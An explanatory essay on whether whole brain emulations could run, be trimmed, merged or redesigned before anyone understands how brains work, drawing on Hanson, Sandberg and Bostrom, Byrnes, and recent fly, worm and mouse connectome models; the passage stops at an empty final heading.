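# Whether brain emulations that nobody understands could be merged, redesigned or built from scratch

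## What it means to run a brain without understanding it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and the connections between them, and run a program that updates the state of every cell as the living tissue would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Most writing on the idea is about when one might be built, whether it would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person as the original.

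An emulation might run before anyone knows how a brain produces thought. Its owners could certainly copy it, since it would be a computer file. It is much less clear whether they could simplify it, merge it with another emulation, move a skill from one emulation to another, improve it by tinkering, or learn enough from it to design a new mind. In his 2012 Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson assumed that in an early period they could do next to none of this. He has worked out in great detail what a society of emulations might be like.

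### Moving a program that nobody has read

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about emulations, Hanson argues by analogy with old software that brains could be emulated before they are understood. A firm may have a program it likes that runs on its old computer but not on its new one. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works, and write a new program based on that guess. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer look like the old one to any program running on it. The old program then runs as before without anyone having to read it.

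The second way still requires knowledge of the old machine. If the program calculates pensions, the programmer writing the emulator needs to know what the old processor does when given an instruction to add two numbers, but doesn't need to know anything about pensions.

In a brain emulation, models of cells would take the place of the processor's manual. Each model describes how incoming signals change the internal state of one type of cell and which signals the cell then sends out. Engineers would fit these models to a scan of one person's brain and connect them as the scan shows. The emulation should then respond to the world as that person would. Hanson tells the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers need to understand only how each cell type processes signals, not why that works at higher levels of organisation.

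The comparison with the old processor is inexact. Somebody designed the processor and wrote a manual for it, but neuroscientists have to work out for themselves how a brain operates. A brain also stores what it has learned in the same tissue that does the processing, whereas the processor was separate from its programs.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use "emulation" in a stricter sense. For them, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, and I its input. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t) and rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the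 same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that reproduced someone's conversation through a different internal process would be a simulation at most.

No model of a brain could meet the definition if it were taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two runs that start almost identically can end up very different. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original brain might have done.

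An emulation has the same organisation as the brain it copies. No engineer chose how the parts divide up the work, and the copying process doesn't arrange them more neatly.

### The three technologies

Hanson says that brain emulation needs three technologies to become good enough. Computers must be cheap, fast and highly parallel. Scanners must record a brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type and which other cells it connects to. Modellers must have an accurate enough model of every type of brain cell. He judges that none of the three is good enough yet, but that all could plausibly be within about a century. The wait will be longer if the models have to include more of the cell's internal structure.

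Sandberg and Bostrom divide the job differently, into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. The middle step, which Hanson covers only briefly, turns images of tissue into a model. Software has to trace each cell through the images, find the synapses (the junctions at which one neuron signals to another), identify the type of every cell and estimate the numbers that the cell models need. This produces a database containing a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, along with the type and condition of each item on the map. It is still an open question how detailed the model has to be. A group at Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to emulation research, is updating Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

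The owners of an emulation would have that database and the rules for updating it, but the database would contain no entry for arithmetic or for the memory of a wedding.

### How much understanding the roadmap asks for

Sandberg and Bostrom put forward the important hypothesis that a database of this kind is enough to emulate a brain. They distinguish detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of cortex is organised and how that structure responds to signals, from functional understanding, which covers why it is organised that way. They think it entirely possible that scientists could know all the brain's parts and interactions without gaining any insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

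They suppose, as an example, that the brain binds the elements of a concept together through neurons that oscillate in step. A modeller who had never heard of this theory, but who modelled the neurons and their connections correctly, would still reproduce the oscillations and therefore the binding.

The claim is weaker than it first sounds, because the two add that emulation would require *some* functional understanding. Researchers need theories to tell which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test whether an emulation is working. On this account, the builders of the first emulation would have broad knowledge of many low-level processes and patchy knowledge of everything above them.

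Hanson makes a similar point to Horgan. He says that explanation comes in degrees and that engineers have already made working substitutes for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, a blog post, he argues that a substitute has to reproduce only the key dimensions of the signals and how each part turns input into output, which is usually a tiny fraction of what goes on physically. He points to the 200,000 people who had artificial ears at the time. Artificial ears show that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without copying all of its physics. They are weaker evidence about the interior of the brain, because researchers knew what an ear was for before they built a replacement.

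In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, objects that the Oxford workshop's white paper did not explicitly address how to identify the workings of an unknown system. This worry is more basic, and it bears on whether emulations could run at all before anyone understood them.

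### What "opaque" means

An emulation is opaque if its builders have a record of all its parts and update rules but do not know what the parts contribute to thought.

The owner of a brain emulation can inspect all of it, down to the strength of any synapse at any moment, and can change any value and set the program running again. But the owner doesn't know which parts produce which abilities. Somebody who wanted to make the emulation better at chess, or to rid it of a phobia, would not know which numbers to change. It is easier to find out what a *given* change does, because the owner can make the change in a copy, run the copy and watch. But each test shows the effect of only one change and doesn't provide a rule for predicting the effects of others.

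Hanson's 2012 phrase "big opaque black box" can mislead, because engineers usually use "black box" to mean a device whose inside they cannot see. Hanson (2016), in a mailing list exchange titled *Critical take on The Age of Em*, made a closer comparison. He likened the brain to object code, the machine instructions that a computer executes, without the source code that programmers wrote. Anyone can inspect object code and alter it byte by byte, but understanding it well enough to build something better is harder.

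### What an owner could still do

An owner can do a good deal with an emulation without understanding it. Hanson lists turning it on or off, copying it, erasing it, and running it fast or slow. Copying also lets the owner save and restore it. Owners can also choose whom to scan, and they can teach an emulation as they would teach a person.

Copying and saving a file work the same way whatever the file contains. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. An owner who disliked how an emulation had turned out could go back to an earlier version. But restoring replaces the whole emulation, so going back to Monday's copy to undo a quarrel on Tuesday also erases whatever else it learned on Tuesday.

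Changing an emulation's speed means carrying out the same updates at a different rate, so it also requires no understanding of what the updates achieve. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. In the 2012 talk he gives the example of a company of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The 21 managers in the top three levels spend most of their time in meetings. One manager running 21 times faster could replace them all and would have far fewer meetings to attend.

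Choosing whom to scan doesn't require understanding the brain, because talent shows in behaviour. A firm that wants good lawyers can scan someone who is already a good lawyer. Hanson imagines that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred people, out of seven billion.

Teaching works because an emulation learns as its original would have. It also becomes far cheaper, since a firm can train one emulation and then copy it a million times. According to Hanson, employers would want productivity to vary a lot among trainees but little among trained workers, which makes sense if they plan to keep the best trainee and copy it.

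Even so, the list leaves a great deal of waste, as one of the lives Hanson sketches shows. A plumber makes a thousand copies of himself at the start of the day. Each does a two-hour job, after which all but one of them end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. The copies have done 2,000 hours of work in total, but the survivor remembers only two of those hours. Anything the other 999 learned on their jobs is lost. Keeping it would require merging the copies, which means making one working mind that retains what separate emulations have learned.

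### A simplification or a claim about brains

In his 2012 talk, Hanson says that people in his scenario can use an emulation only as a whole. They cannot combine parts from different emulations, merge two that have diverged, or take out a single piece, such as the part that does music, and use it alone. He assumes this to simplify his analysis by keeping to an early era, and he says that other things may be possible in later ones. In the talk on the book, he treats the assumption the same way and gives the example that nobody can combine one person's music with another person's memory of a Christmas vacation.

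The book is a little more permissive than the talks. In his summary of the chapter on assumptions, Hanson writes that because complex brains remain poorly understood, emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". He says "usefully" because anyone with access to the file can reorganise an emulation, but it is hard to get one that still works. Even the limited tweaks could have a large effect on wages. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time there are a thousand scanned people competing for jobs and a thousand "useful mind tweaks". He also lets emulations read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity, which requires somebody to know which areas of two brains correspond. The book's emulations are therefore somewhat less opaque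 than those in the talks.

On the mailing list, Hanson went further and argued that opacity was a real difficulty. The dispute was about whether engineers could extract a generic brain, free of any one person's history, from a collection of emulations. He asked readers to imagine dozens of tangled, decades-old financial programs, all in object code and doing similar jobs, and how hard it would be to distil one general program from them.

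Rafal Smigrodzki, his opponent in the thread, replied that brains are a different kind of software. He argued that they organise themselves from a few principles and that whole sciences exist to describe them. He also argued that they are modular, with parts that interact through few, stable connections, so an engineer could change one without disrupting the others. As evidence he cited brain–machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes to bypass large parts of the nervous system and still move a limb. Hanson answered that programs that learn from data would be just as hard to untangle, that nobody knows whether the brain rests on only a few principles, and that one example does not show the brain is more modular than most software.

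Neither Smigrodzki nor Hanson offered a measurement of modularity. Smigrodzki's interface picks up commands on their way to the muscles, which seems very different from extracting an ability that lies deeper in the brain. Hanson mostly points to what Smigrodzki does not know, which is a reason to doubt modularity but not evidence against it.

It matters whether this assumption is a simplification or a claim about brains. A simplification needs no defence, and if someone found a way to merge two emulations, that would only mean that Hanson's early era was over. But a claim about brains can be false for one operation and true for another, because the operations require quite different amounts of knowledge.

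An engineer who wants to run an emulation with less computation by leaving out detail has to know which details its behaviour does not depend on, and tests on copies might reveal that. Merging diverged copies, which began as one emulation and have since had different experiences, requires a way to find what each has learned and write both sets of changes into one network. Removing a part, running it alone or replacing it with someone else's requires a boundary along which to cut. Changing an emulation by trial and error requires a way to score the results and many copies that can be ruined. Designing a new mind from scratch seems to require the missing mapping, or much of it.

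## Whether a brain can be emulated before it is understood

All of these operations presuppose a working emulation that its builders do not understand, and there may never be one. Engineers may have to work out what the parts of a brain do before they can get a model of it to behave properly, in which case they will already know a good deal about those parts when they finish the emulation. Nobody has emulated an animal yet, but researchers have built running models of several nervous systems, and we can learn as much from the mistakes in these models as from the successes.

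### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fruit fly provides the best test so far. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation of an adult fly's central brain, built from a connectome with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections.

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When an upstream neuron fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells, then leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and stays inert for 2.2 milliseconds. The voltage v follows the equation dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest))/T, where g is the input from other cells, v_rest is the resting voltage, and T is 20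 milliseconds. Each spike from an upstream neuron adds an amount w to g, and g decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The size of w is the number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, and its sign is positive if the upstream neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them.

That constant was the only number they fitted, and they did not train the model. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made one motor neuron, MN9, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar. The other numbers came from earlier measurements and models, and the plus or minus sign came from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images.

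Shiu and colleagues then experimented on the model as neuroscientists do on living flies, switching on chosen neurons by sending them random spikes and silencing others by deleting their output. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head, 45 neurons responded at the lowest rate of stimulation and 455 at the highest. MN9 responded more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. This response depended on the wiring, since MN9 fired in every run with the real connection weights but in only one run out of 100 after the weights were randomly shuffled.

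To find out which neurons were responsible, they switched on each of the 200 most active ones by itself, then silenced each in turn while simulating the taste of sugar. They found 47 that could set off MN9, 14 of which were also needed for its normal response to sugar.

They checked such predictions with optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence chosen cells in a living animal. In one screen they tested 106 cell types from the region of the brain that controls feeding. The model predicted that 11 of these would make a fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. So did four of the other 95. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% held. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types in the screen have no effect on the proboscis. Guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87% of them, compared with 95% for the model. Leaving out the screen, 84%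 of the predictions held.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the model, taste neurons of a type called Ir94e suppressed MN9, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues switched these neurons on in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. In a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, one group of touch-sensitive neurons barely excited a key cell in the model, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Anyone reading the wiring diagram would probably have guessed the opposite, because those neurons have 78 synapses onto the cell.

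This is encouraging for people who hope to emulate a brain without understanding it. The neuron rule contains no theory of feeding, and it also worked for grooming without being refitted. But Shiu and colleagues still relied on knowledge of function for the model's inputs and outputs, since they knew which neurons detect sugar and what MN9 does. They chose feeding and grooming because earlier experiments had established a lot about both circuits, so they could check the model against those findings, which they could not do for most of the brain.

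### Where the fly model fails

Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits another neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing Scapula, which releases the feeding neuron from inhibition. In the model, however, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect.

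Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. These are signalling molecules that can act well beyond the synapse. The researchers disrupted a gene in Usnea alone that cells need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silenced.

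Many of the results also depend on an assumption about glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit a fly's neurons. Nobody can yet tell which it does at every connection, so Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the reverse, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the fitted constant by 30% had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 85% at worst.

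The model also omits the shapes of neurons, electrical junctions between cells and internal states such as hunger, and its synapses never change. Shiu and colleagues do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. A fly that could neither learn nor get hungry would soon stop behaving like the original, so the model falls well short of an emulation.

With both Phantom and Usnea, the modellers could tell something was wrong only because somebody had already manipulated those neurons in living flies and watched what happened.

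### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a film that seemed to show much faster progress. In it, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, while its brain's neurons flicker alongside. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes how the company's engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body. The two models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a virtual leg switches on taste neurons in the brain model, and activity in a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, makes the virtual fly turn, walk, groom or feed. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of the few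 they used should act, and they left leg movement to controllers trained to imitate real walking.

So the film is weak evidence about the brain model. Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that the film would look much the same if a short script replaced the entire connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward. He adds that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, to turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of these neurons.

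Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same point by experiment. They attached the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body that another group had published in 2025. They connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically. All of the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired "brain" would have worked just as well.

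In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says modellers should check whether random wiring produces the same behaviour. Shiu's original brain model passed a test of this kind when the shuffled version failed to drive MN9. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in the same article that Eon has not published enough for anyone to know how its embodied fly would do. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, acknowledges that the embodied fly is not a full copy of a fly. Some of Eon's advisers were also unhappy with the announcement. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who had warned Eon not to make the claim without very good evidence, and notes that Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment.

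A better map of the fly may help. In June 2026, an international team published a connectome of the brain and nerve cord together in *Nature*. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the team's finding that the neurons controlling a body part mostly get their strongest input from sensors in that part, while the central brain influences them only weakly. The finding comes from simulating how signals spread through the map, and experiments have not yet confirmed it. If it is right, a model of the brain alone omits much of what produces a fly's behaviour.

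### Worms, mice and missing measurements

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count about ten complete connectomes of individual worms. Models that combine the neurons with a simulated body and surroundings now reproduce some basic behaviours. Such limited progress after four decades with a complete map suggests that modellers need more than the wiring. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the worm's connections alone did not predict well how activity spreads, apparently because its neurons also signal outside their synapses. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the rule that worked for the fly would be wrong for them.

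In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a much larger simulation, of a mouse cortex, on the Fugaku supercomputer. SciTechDaily reports that it had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and that it represented the branches of individual cells, which the fly model ignores. The team drew on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connectivity. They can't have copied the wiring of one mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The simulation is therefore of mouse cortex in general and contains nothing that any particular mouse has learned.

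*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest simulation of a human brain, which had as many neurons as a real one and wiring based on magnetic resonance images of one person. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay from January 2026, notes that the images were far too coarse to show individual cells, so the team had to guess at the connections between neurons. The simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of real speed.

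Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data now limits these models more than a lack of ideas or computing power. A connectome shows which cells are connected, but it doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires, and nobody can yet infer these reliably from structure. Modellers can get them by recording from the living animal, but no team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any species at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons. Researchers can image dead tissue for years, but physical limits restrict recording from a whole living mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect wiring maps of larger brains well before comparable recordings.

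### Byrnes's case for reverse engineering

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms work, thinks that more data of this kind would not be enough. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he writes that an emulation's source code could be an enormous list, in which neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects through a certain type of synapse to neuron 935783951. Or it could resemble a complicated machine-learning program, with learning algorithms and sensibly named variables such as "prediction error vector", into which engineers load what one person's brain has learned. Engineers need a connectome for either. But Byrnes expects those who write the list to fail, because they will not know which properties of the cells matter or what to fix when the emulation malfunctions.

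He hopes he is wrong, because an emulation that nobody could alter without breaking it seems safer to him than one that anybody could redesign.

One of his examples concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so in a model built faithfully from a connectome they would fire out of step and the milk would not flow. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades on the problem. In Leng's 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other substances from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs, and these substances spread through the tissue to neighbouring cells. A modeller could not have learned to include this from the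 wiring diagram. Leng's group kept looking because they knew what the cells do and could see that their explanation was incomplete.

Taste aversion shows how a mechanism can also spoil the measurements that go into a model. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum of neurons in the insular cortex, where a new taste starts two chemical processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Suppose a technician characterises one of these neurons by stimulating it and recording its response over the next few seconds. The response depends partly on what the animal ate that morning, so two identical tests can give different results. The technician might attribute the difference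 to noise, but somebody who knew that animals connect food with sickness hours later would know to look for a slow process.

The other six examples are shorter:

- a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons rather than two, one of them running backwards
- small circuits, such as the few dozen neurons that control the rhythm of a lobster's stomach, that have resisted full explanation for decades
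- the failure to reproduce everything *C. elegans* does, though Byrnes admits that he doesn't know this case well
- lasting changes in the nucleus of a neuron, where it may store some information through gene expression
- glial cells, which are not neurons, with genes whose activity follows a daily rhythm and influences behaviour
- receptors that start chains of reactions inside a cell, with almost any effect over almost any length of time

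Byrnes uses the thalamus example to argue that listing every kind of component could be as much work as explaining every circuit. He thinks there are at most a few thousand circuits to explain, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain. But the same genes specify the components, so by his own reasoning the list of components is limited too. Compiling a long list would take a lot of work, but that alone doesn't mean anyone has to understand thought.

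The oxytocin case is more troublesome, but it does not strictly prove that modellers must know what the bursts are for. They could record from the living cells, notice that these fire together while the model's cells do not, and look for the cause without knowing that the bursts have anything to do with milk. For recordings to replace knowledge of function, however, they would have to cover nearly every cell, last for hours, and include the situations that matter, such as a suckling infant. Nobody has recordings like that for any animal, and for large brains they may never exist. Without them, modellers need to know what each part of the brain is supposed to do to notice when the model's version doesn't do it.

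The fly model is a small example of this. Shiu and colleagues caught the error with Usnea through feeding experiments. To correct it, they would have to find out which neuropeptide Usnea releases, which cells it affects and how.

### The case for building first

Hanson argues partly from evolution that a model can leave out most of a cell's physics. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he reasons that evolution has shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the tissue. Brain cells are small and made of ordinary atoms, and he thinks scientists will understand within a millennium at most how each kind handles signals.

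None of Byrnes's examples refutes this. A modeller who knows that oxytocin leaks from a dendrite can add that signal to the model. But the examples show that the list of things to model includes more than spikes and synapses, and Hanson's argument provides no way to tell when that list is complete. A deadline of a millennium also leaves plenty of time for people to learn how the brain works.

Others in the field put their hopes in cheaper data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. For the mouse, an Asimov Press essay cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human checking of traced neurons another $7–21 billion. The work would have taken up to 17 years. The essay's author now thinks that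 about $100 million and five years would be enough, for three reasons. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and then trace its neurons with light microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed protein labels that give each neuron its own colour. And PATHFINDER, a program from Google, does much of the checking that people used to do.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain would cost less than $1.50 per neuron. At the same price, mapping a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would cost roughly $120 billion. This is a forecast, and human neurons may well cost more to map than a mouse's. The author found the idea absurd in 2023, but now considers it plausible that the essay's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. He also expects much of the understanding to come from building such models.

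Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way to make up for the recordings that will be missing for larger brains. Researchers would first study worms, fish and flies, in which they can measure structure, activity and the effects of disturbing single cells, ideally in the same individual. They would learn how a neuron's structure and molecules relate to its behaviour, then apply this to larger brains for which they have little more than a map. This may be the best hope for an emulation that nobody understands at all, because the relation could take the form of a trained network that predicts how a cell will behave without anyone knowing why. Such a network could miss any mechanism that small animals lack, and nobody knows how well it would work for a human cortex.

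A commenter on Byrnes's post would go further and not model cells at all. He suggests filming and monitoring a mouse in great detail, training a network to act like the mouse, and later using brain scans to help set the network's weights. Strictly speaking, he says, this needs no neuroscience. However, a network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions.

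*Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, is more cautious about what anyone will be able to measure. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Zhang and her colleagues rank brain models by how fine and complete the measurements behind them are and how often researchers can renew them, instead of by the number of neurons. For a human brain, they expect a patchwork of electron microscopy for a few small regions, statistical estimates of cell types and circuits elsewhere, and magnetic resonance imaging to link the model to one person.

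A digital twin is a model that stays linked to a living person and changes as that person does. An emulation does not need repeated measurements, since it is supposed to develop independently after the scan, but it does need detailed and complete ones. In a patchwork model, most synapses would be typical of people in general, so the model would lack whatever the person's brain had stored in them. Such a model might be useful in medicine, but it would not be an emulation of any particular person.

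### How opaque the first emulations would be

If Byrnes is right, the builders of the first emulation would understand much of it. They would know how the brain produces hunger and sleep, how its hormones act, and what rules govern how its connections change with experience. Byrnes expects people to use that knowledge quickly, for example by giving an emulation ten times as many cortical neurons or replacing its innate drives with a wish to raise a company's share price. Knowing the learning rules might even let them grow a new mind.

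Even then, nobody would understand much of the emulation. In Byrnes's picture, the well-labelled program holds what one person has learned in huge tables of numbers that nobody can read. The emulation's owner might know how to reduce its appetite but be unable to tell which numbers encode its knowledge of French.

The fly model suggests something between the emulations that Hanson and Byrnes have in mind. One crude rule worked well enough for most of the neurons that Shiu and colleagues could check, but the exceptions needed individual study. If larger brains are similar, builders would use general rules where they worked and investigate closely where they didn't. They would then best understand the parts that had given them the most trouble. Those are likely to include the hypothalamus, where cells signal in unusual ways and a fault soon shows up in eating or sleep. A fault in the tissue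 that stores somebody's knowledge of contract law would be much harder to notice, so the builders would have had less reason to find out how that tissue works.

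## Making an emulation cheaper by leaving out detail

Builders who don't know which details matter will probably include too many. Their first emulation may track slow chemical processes in every cell, and so cost far more to run than necessary. Its owners would have a strong reason to trim it, because an emulation that costs more than a human worker's wage, after allowing for its speed, has little commercial use. Trimming was the first change to emulations that people argued about, and it is the mildest one possible, since the aim is for the emulation to behave exactly as before.

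### The 2008 exchange

In "Emulations Go Foom", a November 2008 blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined companies racing to build the first emulation. He expected the winning company to use as much detail as it could afford until it had an emulation that people could talk to. The company would then "try multitudes of ways to cut corners" while checking that the emulation stayed sane. He thought it would easily cut the emulation's cost by several factors of ten, but that further savings would soon become hard to find. He expected a few insights to bring large savings, but most of the savings to come from many small improvements.

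Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, doubted that anyone could make an emulation so much more efficient without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch. Saying we could emulate a whole bird, he wrote, is a much weaker claim than saying we could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it works. He also argued that any technology able to make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would be powerful enough to upgrade it. If so, Hanson's era of cheap emulations that nobody can improve would end as soon as it began.

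Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably be far too detailed. He thought Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap supported his view.

### Two ways to save computation

Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's example, that a program models a bird down to the atoms in its feathers. An engineer could bend one of the virtual feathers, record how it springs back, and write a model with the same weight and stiffness that needs much less computation. The engineer could check the new feather against the old one without knowing anything about flight. Removing every second feather would also reduce the computation, but no test on a single feather would show whether the bird could still fly.

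Swapping the feather model is a local replacement, in which the new part needs less computation but turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Removing feathers, however, changes what the program computes.

Software emulators already use local replacements. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a program that relies on its old computer's mathematical functions. The emulator doesn't have to imitate every step of those functions, because the new processor can calculate the same answer in its own way. But if an analogue video effect depends on quirks of the old electronics, the emulator may have to simulate those electronics in detail.

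The obvious part of a brain emulation to replace is the model of a neuron. The owner can record everything that enters and leaves one neuron in the detailed emulation, give the same inputs to a model that needs less computation, and compare the outputs. Nobody has to know what the neuron contributes to thought. The shortage of recordings that holds back models of living brains would not matter here, because the owner can read every quantity in the emulation at every moment. Unusual signals would also be less of a problem. If the detailed emulation includes oxytocin leaking from a dendrite, the leak is one of the neuron's outputs under the emulation's update rules, and the replacement model has to reproduce it.

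### What each level of detail costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to emulate a human brain in real time. Each row of the table is for an emulation that includes more detail than the one in the row above.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | average activity of each group | 10¹⁵ |
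| Spiking neurons | when each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical compartments | voltages and ion channels in small pieces of each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolites | concentrations of small molecules and transmitters | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| Protein complexes | the states of assembled proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | where these sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
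| Single molecules | the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

These figures are rough. The compartment figure assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, about a thousand operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second. Sandberg and Bostrom call such estimates "quite debatable", and their inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸.

Even so, the gaps between the rows are very large. A model of spiking neurons needs 10,000 times less computation than a model of electrical compartments, which is more than the thousandfold saving that Yudkowsky mentioned. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites. Two suggested that some elements might have to be modelled down to protein complexes or their distribution, at least at first, but that most of a mature emulation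 could run on spiking neurons or compartments. Hanson was right that the roadmap supports him on this, since it says that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones because nobody will yet have the experience to tell which elements are necessary.

However, the table lists only the resources each level would require, not which levels would work. A coarse model can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is not sensitive to the details at smaller scales. Physicists can predict how a laser beam builds up without following each atom because lasers have this property, which turbulent fluids lack. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level above atoms, but they don't know which.

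### Cheaper neurons

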